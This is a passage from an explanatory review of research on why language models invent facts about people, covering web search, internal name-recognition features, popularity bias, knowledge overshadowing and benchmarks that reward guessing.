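Searching the web should help most with obscure people, because the model no longer has to rely on what it learned in training. Mallen and colleagues found early evidence for this. Passages from Wikipedia improved a model's answers about little-known subjects, but misleading passages sometimes made it wrong about well-known ones.

Search helped less in Zhao, Goyal and colleagues' longer texts. Models with search lost less accuracy on rare names than models without it. But when the researchers turned search off, three of the four models got somewhat worse and the fourth, Perplexity's Sonar-Large, got slightly better. Sonar-Large also did worse than Llama 3 70B, the model it was built on. It wrote about 41 facts per text, compared with Llama's 30, and a larger share of them lacked support. That works out to roughly six unsupported facts per text for Sonar-Large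 and four for Llama.

The researchers examined 119 facts that an automatic checker had marked as unsupported in the output of two other models with search, Command R and Command R+. In 44 percent of cases, the model had found the right information but then departed from it. Another 18 percent involved web pages that contradicted one another, and only 4 percent came from irrelevant search results. The checker was wrong in 28 percent of cases.

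These models date from 2024, and later ones may use search results more faithfully. Jung and Gonen observed that recent versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude search before answering and, as a result, often decline to answer questions about invented names, probably because the search finds nothing. They warn that searching may help less with rare subjects that do produce a few results.

Giving models access to search could create a new peak in errors about moderately known people. A search for someone with no public record returns nothing, which gives the model a clear reason to decline, while a search for a celebrity returns many pages that mostly agree. A search for a mid-career professor may return a staff page, an old conference biography and an article about a namesake. The model then has enough material to begin writing, but no single page that covers the professor's whole life. To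 test whether models add details that the pages don't support, researchers could give search-equipped models the same biography request for people at each level of page views and count both refusals and false facts.

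## Why a missing fact is replaced by a typical one

When a model gives someone a false Harvard doctorate, it has started to write about the person instead of declining, given Harvard a higher probability than the real university, and named a university when it could have left that detail out. Researchers have studied all three steps, mostly by changing the person or the fact they ask about. They have rarely changed the kind of text they ask for, so the role of genre is largely inferred.

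### How a familiar name leads to an answer

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs inside models that they recognise a name. They used sparse autoencoders, which break down the numbers inside a model into separate features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing. They mainly studied two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, asking about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong.

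Whatever kind of thing a name belonged to, one feature responded almost only to known names, such as LeBron James. Another responded almost only to unknown names, such as Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan."

Ferrando and colleagues then changed the strength of these features while the smaller Gemma model answered 100 questions about unknown entities. When they strengthened the unfamiliar-name feature, the model declined almost every time. When they removed it, the model refused much less often. Strengthening the familiar-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The changes were about twice as large as the internal values they were added to, so the results show that these features can control refusals,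 but not how much they affect refusals in normal use.

The test provides little evidence about moderately known people. Ferrando and colleagues discarded entities that fell between known and unknown, and they counted an entity as known if the model got two facts about it right. A professor would have been in the same group as LeBron James even if the model had learned only the professor's field and employer.

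Brzezinka (2026) shows in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* that a familiar name does not guarantee a correct description. He asked four sizes of the Polish model Bielik to describe 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes in one sentence each, giving only their names. Even in the smallest model, measurements taken before the answer began separated the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly. Yet that model described 0 of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts, and the larger models described 2, 10 and 19.

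The small models mostly identified the athlete correctly but added false achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Some answers failed only because the length limit cut them short. More lenient grading that ignored harmless omissions gives 6, 16, 24 and 33 athletes instead. The results still show that a model can recognise a name long before it can describe the person reliably.

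Brzezinka counted only two refusals in 2,520 answers from the Bielik models, although two thirds of the answers were about obscure or invented athletes. The models had a signal that a name was unfamiliar, but it had almost no effect on what they wrote. In Gemma, by contrast, Ferrando and colleagues found features carrying this signal in the version without chat training, and the same features affected refusals in the chat version. They suggest that chat training repurposed an existing signal.

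Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to decline by default. Features that promote refusal are active whenever a user asks a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. Michael Batkin is an unknown name, and when asked which sport he plays, the model apologised and replied that it had no record of him. When researchers switched on the features for a known answer, it named a seemingly random sport instead.

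Claude 3.5 Haiku made the same kind of error without any interference from researchers when asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks," a famous paper in his field that other people wrote. The familiar-name features were active, though less so than for Michael Jordan, and when researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. This fits the claim about middling fame, but it compares only two people. The mechanism is also incomplete, because switching on the unfamiliar-name features did not stop the model from answering a question about Jordan.

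Current models still treat some names as familiar when they shouldn't. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise 14 to 20 percent of invented names as specific people. A few of those names may belong to real people by chance, but the models are unlikely to have learned much about those people.

Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature in a Gemma chat model that tended to be more active before wrong answers. When they compared a wrong answer with a correct one, the feature was more active before the wrong one about 73 percent of the time. In ordinary web text, the same feature responds to statements that something is undisclosed or still under investigation, such as a police report that doesn't give a man's condition. This might explain why ChatGPT said that the cause of Tony Polanco's supposed death had never been disclosed. A model's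 lack of information could lead it to produce the standard wording of a news report, which readers would take as a fact about the case. But ChatGPT is a different model, and nobody has examined its features while it wrote about Polanco.

None of these experiments compared genres, so there is no direct evidence that a model is more likely to answer a request for an obituary than one for a biography. The features respond to the name, and they worked similarly for players, films and songs.

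### Why popular values win

Once a model has started a sentence about a doctorate, it needs a university. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, argue that uneven training text teaches models to pay too little attention to the subject of such a sentence. They treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as a person, "took a doctorate at" and a university. A model should learn the probability of the object given both of the others, but it may learn only how often each object follows the relation:

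$$P(\text{object} \mid \text{subject, relation}) \;\rightarrow\; P(\text{object} \mid \text{relation}).$$

Their example is a training text that says Brand A's shoes are red 1,000 times as often as it says Brand B's shoes are blue. A model can do well on this text by predicting "red" after "shoes are," whatever the brand.

A short calculation shows how well. During training, a model's loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If it ignores the brand and predicts red with a probability of 1,000/1,001, its average loss on the colour is

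$$-\frac{1000}{1001}\ln\frac{1000}{1001} - \frac{1}{1001}\ln\frac{1}{1001} \approx 0.008.$$

If the two colours were equally common, ignoring the brand would produce a loss of about 0.69, nearly 90 times as much. Training therefore does much less to correct a model that ignores the brand when one colour dominates. A model with enough capacity could still learn both facts and bring the loss to zero, so the imbalance makes the error likely but not inevitable.

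Liu and colleagues checked whether models had learned some of the facts they got wrong. The small model Qwen3-4B answered 13 percent of the questions in PopQA correctly, but the right answer was among its 50 most probable answers for 32 percent of the questions. For the larger Qwen3-14B, the figures were 19 and 42 percent. They take this to mean that the models were giving popular falsehoods in place of facts they had learned.

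Some of the extra hits may be luck. Fifty guesses at a person's occupation will often include the right one, even if the model has learned nothing about the person. Liu and colleagues describe a case in which a model was asked what the town of Yungay is the capital of. It ranked the correct answer, Yungay Province, 29th, with a probability of about 6 in 10³³. The question already contains the province's name, so the ranking is little evidence of hidden knowledge.

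Their training experiment is more convincing. When they trained Qwen3-4B further on the true answers, its accuracy on PopQA rose from 13 to 30 percent. When they also trained it to make its usual wrong answers less probable, accuracy reached 38 percent. This further gain suggests that competition from popular values was part of the problem. But they trained and tested the model on the same kind of facts, so the improvement may not extend to other kinds.

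### How often the wrong answer is the more popular one

*Popular but Wrong* examines ChatGPT's wrong answers about who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born. Roughly 40 to 70 percent of them named a more popular person or place than the correct one, as measured by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover each.

These percentages sound like strong evidence, but a wrong answer with no bias towards popularity would still be more popular than the truth about half the time. The low end of the range is therefore no evidence of bias at all. The medians show where the bias is clear:

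| What ChatGPT got wrong | Popularity of the true answer (median) | Popularity of ChatGPT's answer (median) | Different answers per 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A film's director | 21 | 5 | 79 |
| A song's performer | 31.5 | 39 | 82 |
| A basketball player's birthplace | 75 | 186 | 13 |

When ChatGPT got basketball players' birthplaces wrong, it named much better-known cities. These cities were also more popular than the birthplaces it got right, which had a median popularity of 132. But when it got a film's director wrong, it typically named someone more obscure than the real one.

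The wrong birthplaces were also much more repetitive. This is partly because the basketball set had the most questions and the lowest accuracy, and repeats become more common as errors accumulate. But birthplaces also have typical values, since many players come from a few large cities, while no director has made a comparable share of all films.

The kinds of detail in a biography probably differ in the same way. Universities and major prizes resemble birthplaces, because many people share a few of them, while dissertation titles are more like film directors, which are less often shared. If this is right, a study that counted only repeated values would miss many of the errors in details such as dissertation titles.

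Models can also give a popular wrong answer a high probability, so a high probability does not rule out a guess. Across six models and three sets of questions, the models gave their incorrect answers an average probability of 0.765. For films and songs, wrong answers generally received higher probabilities when Wikipedia pages more often mentioned them together with the subject of the question. For basketball players, this relationship mostly disappeared, perhaps because few pages mention a player together with any particular city.

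### Overshadowed facts

Zhang, Li and colleagues describe a closely related effect in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025). When asked for a famous singer in North Korea, a model named the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, because the strong link between "North Korea" and Kim outweighed the word "singer". The researchers call this overshadowing. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) had already used the idea to predict errors before a model answers.

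To measure the effect, they trained models from scratch on artificial sentences. Two groups of sentences shared most of their wording but differed in one detail and in how they ended. One group was more common than the other, by a ratio between 2 to 1 and 100 to 1. The researchers counted how often a model gave the common ending to a sentence from the rare group, and divided this by how often it recalled the common ending correctly. The resulting relative error rate $R$ rose with the logarithm of the ratio $P$:

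$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c},$$

where $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants that depend on the set-up. An increase from 2 to 1 to 10 to 1 therefore adds as much error as an increase from 10 to 1 to 50 to 1. All the training sentences were true, so the models did not learn these errors from false statements.

The error rate also rose when the shared wording was longer relative to the detail that distinguished the sentences. This could matter for genres such as obituaries, where two texts may share whole sentences except for the name, which is only a few tokens long. But Zhang and colleagues used sequences of random tokens, and real biographies contain many clues to a person's identity besides the name.

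Zhang and colleagues' finding that larger models had higher relative error rates in this test needs similar caution, because larger models usually do better on questions about real people and things, as the Qwen models did on PopQA. They attribute the higher rates to larger models' greater tendency to compress what they learn into general patterns. A larger model may learn more rare facts overall and still be more likely to replace the ones it has learned only weakly.

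### Combining memory with the typical value

These findings fit a simple formula:

$$P(\text{value}) = w \times P(\text{value recalled for this person}) + (1-w) \times P(\text{value typical for this slot and genre}).$$

The weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1. It is high when the model has a strong link between the person and the fact, and low when it has almost no link.

Ines Corvald, an invented economist, took her doctorate at Leeds and now teaches at Manchester. Suppose that what a model has learned about her favours Leeds by 70 to 30, and that Harvard and Oxford are the most common universities in published biographies of economists. The numbers in this table are made up to illustrate the formula, which is not an established law.

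| University | Recalled for Corvald | Typical for the genre | Result if w = 0.9 | Result if w = 0.3 | Result if w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds (true) | 70% | 1% | 63.1% | 21.7% | 7.9% |
| Manchester | 30% | 2% | 27.2% | 10.4% | 4.8% |
| Harvard | 0% | 20% | 2.0% | 14.0% | 18.0% |
| Oxford | 0% | 15% | 1.5% | 10.5% | 13.5% |
| All others | 0% | 62% | 6.2% | 43.4% | 55.8% |

When $w$ is 0.3, the probability of Leeds is $0.3 \times 70 + 0.7 \times 1 = 21.7$ percent. Leeds is still the most likely answer, so a model that always picks the most probable token would get it right, but one that picks at random according to the probabilities would get it wrong nearly four times in five. Once $w$ falls below about 0.21, Harvard becomes more likely than Leeds, and even the first model gives Corvald a Harvard doctorate.

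The formula can produce both kinds of error that Cheang and colleagues counted. Manchester, an associated error, comes from Corvald's own career, while Harvard comes from the biographies of other economists. As $w$ falls, errors like Manchester become rarer and errors like Harvard become more common.

The formula alone doesn't predict a peak at moderate fame, because it gives the most typical values to the people the model has learned least about.

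Nor does $w$ depend only on what a model has learned. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, models chose the wrong one of two scientists in many cases even though they could answer the deciding question correctly when it came alone. The researchers explain this with a more general version of the formula, in which the probability of an answer is a sum over many possible associations:

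$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{associations}} P(\text{association} \mid \text{prompt}) \times P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt, association}).$$

An association that appears far more often than another in the training text can dominate the sum. For example, a description might say that a physicist did not formulate special relativity, and a model could still answer Einstein because his name so often appears with the theory. The researchers' derivation assumes that the prompt favours neither candidate, which is a strong assumption when the prompt contains a fact that rules one of them out.

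A model adds up scores for each possible token and then converts them to probabilities, so two influences combine more like a multiplication than a weighted average. If a link with the person makes a university ten times as likely and the genre makes it ten times as likely again, together they make it roughly a hundred times as likely. This would favour prestigious universities with some connection to the person, as Harvard and MIT had with Zuckerman.

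Researchers could estimate both parts of the formula. Zhang and colleagues compare a model's predictions before and after hiding words in the prompt. If hiding a person's name barely changes the predicted university, the prediction comes from the slot and the genre. Liu and colleagues found that a model's most frequent answers to 1,000 questions of one type closely resembled its most frequent answers to a much larger set, with a rank correlation of 0.85. So about 1,000 requests would be enough to list a model's usual values for one slot in one genre. So far, researchers have made such lists by type of question. These lists show that slots have defaults, but not whether the defaults differ between a biography and an obituary.

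### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues argue that training would produce some false statements even if the training text contained no errors. They start by turning any language model into a judge of true and false statements. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a high enough probability. They then prove that a model which generates text must make at least about twice as many errors as this judge:

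$$\text{error rate} \geq 2 \times (\text{judge's error rate}) - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of valid statements and $|E|$ is the number of plausible false ones. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration by comparing how often statements above the judge's threshold occur in the training text and in the model's output. Kalai and colleagues show that the usual training method tends to keep $\delta$ small.

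A person's name and job don't reveal their birthday, for example, so a judge that has never seen the date can't tell it from the 364 wrong ones. A model that hasn't seen the date either, but gives one anyway, will usually be wrong.

To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once. Suppose a training text has ten statements about birthdays. Five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two each give a different mayor's. The singleton rate is 2 out of 10, or 20 percent. According to an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, this is also roughly the chance that the next birthday question will concern someone who isn't in the text. The reasoning is that if many people appear only once, many others have probably been missed.

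With $N$ training examples, the theorem says that

$$\text{error rate} \geq \text{singleton rate} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

with a probability of at least 99 percent, where $|E|$ is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, a singleton rate of 20 percent and a perfectly calibrated model, the bound is 7.7 percent with a million examples and 18.9 percent with a billion. The popular summary, that 20 percent of facts appearing once means at least 20 percent errors, therefore holds only approximately and for very large collections.

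Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model could remember every birthday it has seen, even those it saw only once, and still have an error rate close to the singleton rate because of errors about people it has never seen. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a model must get the singletons themselves wrong. But real models often fail to learn facts that appear only once or twice, so they may make more errors than the bound requires, including errors about moderately known people whose birthdays are in the training text.

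The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Each question has one correct answer, which was chosen at random from equally likely options and doesn't depend on the answers to other questions.
- The training text contains no false answers, and there is only one way to write each fact.
- Users ask about the same people as the training text does, in the same proportions.
- The model is calibrated.

The first assumption suits birthdays better than universities. A Danish hydrologist is more likely to have a doctorate from Copenhagen than from Lima, so an informed guess will sometimes be right. The bound also becomes useless for slots with few possible values. If a question has only ten plausible wrong answers, $2/|E|$ equals 20 percent and cancels the whole singleton rate in the example. The theorem therefore does not establish whether a model will add a spouse or give the wrong number of children.

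Because all the options are equally likely, the theorem also can't explain why errors cluster around typical values. It explains why a fact is missing, and Liu and colleagues' argument about popular objects better explains what replaces it.

The argument assumes that the model is calibrated. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no false statements, but it is badly calibrated because that reply is uncommon in its training text. Kalai and colleagues therefore regard hallucinations as hard to avoid only in base models, before developers train them to behave as assistants.

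### Tests that reward guessing

According to Kalai and colleagues, that later training fails to remove the guesses because developers compete on tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of uncertainty. If a model has a 22 percent chance of being right about Corvald's doctorate, a guess scores 0.22 points on average and "I don't know" scores none, so guessing is the better strategy, as it would be with any smaller chance above zero.

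"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten widely used tests, nine of which give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, may give some, but its scoring could still rank an admission of uncertainty below a passable answer with invented details.

Their remedy is to state a required level of confidence, $t$, in each question and to subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If $p$ is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

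$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 50 percent, a wrong answer costs one point, and the guess about Corvald would lose 0.57 points on average. At 90 percent, it costs nine points. For 75 percent, the paper gives a penalty of two points, but its own formula gives three.

The argument shows that the tests create an incentive, but not how much of the invention in biographies comes from it. A model trained under the proposed scoring might still fill gaps in longer texts. Permission to decline does not always stop a model from guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, to be given only if the model knew it. Read in the requested order of day and month, its answers were 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

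A biography also differs from an exam question because the model can usually leave out a detail without admitting that it doesn't know it. The reward for guessing therefore explains a false answer to "Where did she take her doctorate?" better than it explains an invented prize that the user didn't ask about. For unrequested details, a preference for longer and fuller answers may matter more. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, mention earlier evidence that models used as judges favour longer responses.

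### What changes when the person stays the same

Zhao and colleagues also ran an experiment close to the one needed to test the claim about genre. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of the same 183 people whom Min and colleagues had used, and changed only the requested length. The share of atomic facts that were correct fell from 94.5 percent at 100 words to 92.2 percent at 200 words and 90.5 percent at about 500 words.

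The share of false facts rose from 5.5 to 9.5 percent as the biographies became about five times as long. If the number of facts grew in proportion to the length, the longest biographies contained almost nine times as many false facts as the shortest. An automatic checker judged the facts, and it agreed with human checkers on 89 percent of facts in a separate sample. Its mistakes make the exact percentages uncertain, but they could have created the trend only if they varied with length.

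One way a longer text could become less accurate is that an early error leads to later ones. To test this, Zhao and colleagues put a false detail into the first sentence of each biography, such as a wrong birth date for Harrison Ford, and had GPT-4o continue. The second sentence was only half a percentage point less accurate than usual, and the text after the first sentence was slightly more accurate overall.

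This result doesn't necessarily contradict the obituary cases, where a false death led to a false date, age and cause, because a report of a death requires further details and a wrong birth date doesn't. Repeating the experiment with "He died in 2019" as the false detail would be a better test of those cases.

GPT-4o's 200-word account of a person's career was about 92.5 percent correct whether it followed a short or a long account of their early life. This suggests that more preceding text does not by itself make GPT-4o less accurate. It is also a reason not to apply Zhang and colleagues' result about shared wording directly to long biographies by GPT-4o.

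Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model runs out of reliable facts. They compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two topics, and combined the results so that both versions covered the same topics at the same total length. For early life and career, 86.0 percent of the facts were correct when each topic had its own 400-word text, and 88.3 percent when both topics shared a 400-word text. The other pairs of topics showed similar differences. A model that has to write more about one part of a life apparently uses up what it has learned and starts guessing.

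One of their own examples suggests that running out of facts isn't the whole explanation. In a 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o gave February 2010 as the date he became chief justice in Andhra Pradesh. In the 200-word version, it gave 2009, which the checker marked as unsupported. The model didn't simply lack a date, since it had produced a supported one in the shorter text. The change in sentence led to a different year, much as a change in $w$ would in the formula.

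The effect of length is separate from the effect of genre. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) compares more kinds of text and reports average hallucination rates of about 23 percent for biographies, 29 percent for summaries and 4 percent for descriptions of structured data. But its examples come from six older collections with different subjects and sources, so the rates can't show what would happen if one person's life were written up in several ways. Axelsson and Skantze kept the task the same and changed whether the person was real, whereas the test needed here would keep the person the same and change the kind of text.

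*FictionalQA* (2025) presents the same invented facts in model-written news articles, social media posts, encyclopedia entries and blog posts. In a related experiment, researchers could train one model on the news articles and another on the encyclopedia entries, then ask both for the same biography. Any difference in the details they added would come from the genre of the training text, because the facts would be identical. No one seems to have published the more direct comparison, in which one model writes a biography, an obituary and a reference letter for each of many real people.

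For now, the most useful clue may be that GPT-4o was less accurate on some topics than on others. When early life was paired with personal life instead of career, accuracy in the single-topic texts fell from 86.0 to 82.5 percent. Early life was in both pairs, so the drop comes from GPT-4o being less accurate on personal life than on career. An obituary usually says more about a person's family than a professional biography does, so GPT-4o should make more errors in an obituary than in a professional biography of the same person and length, even if it handles both genres the same way.
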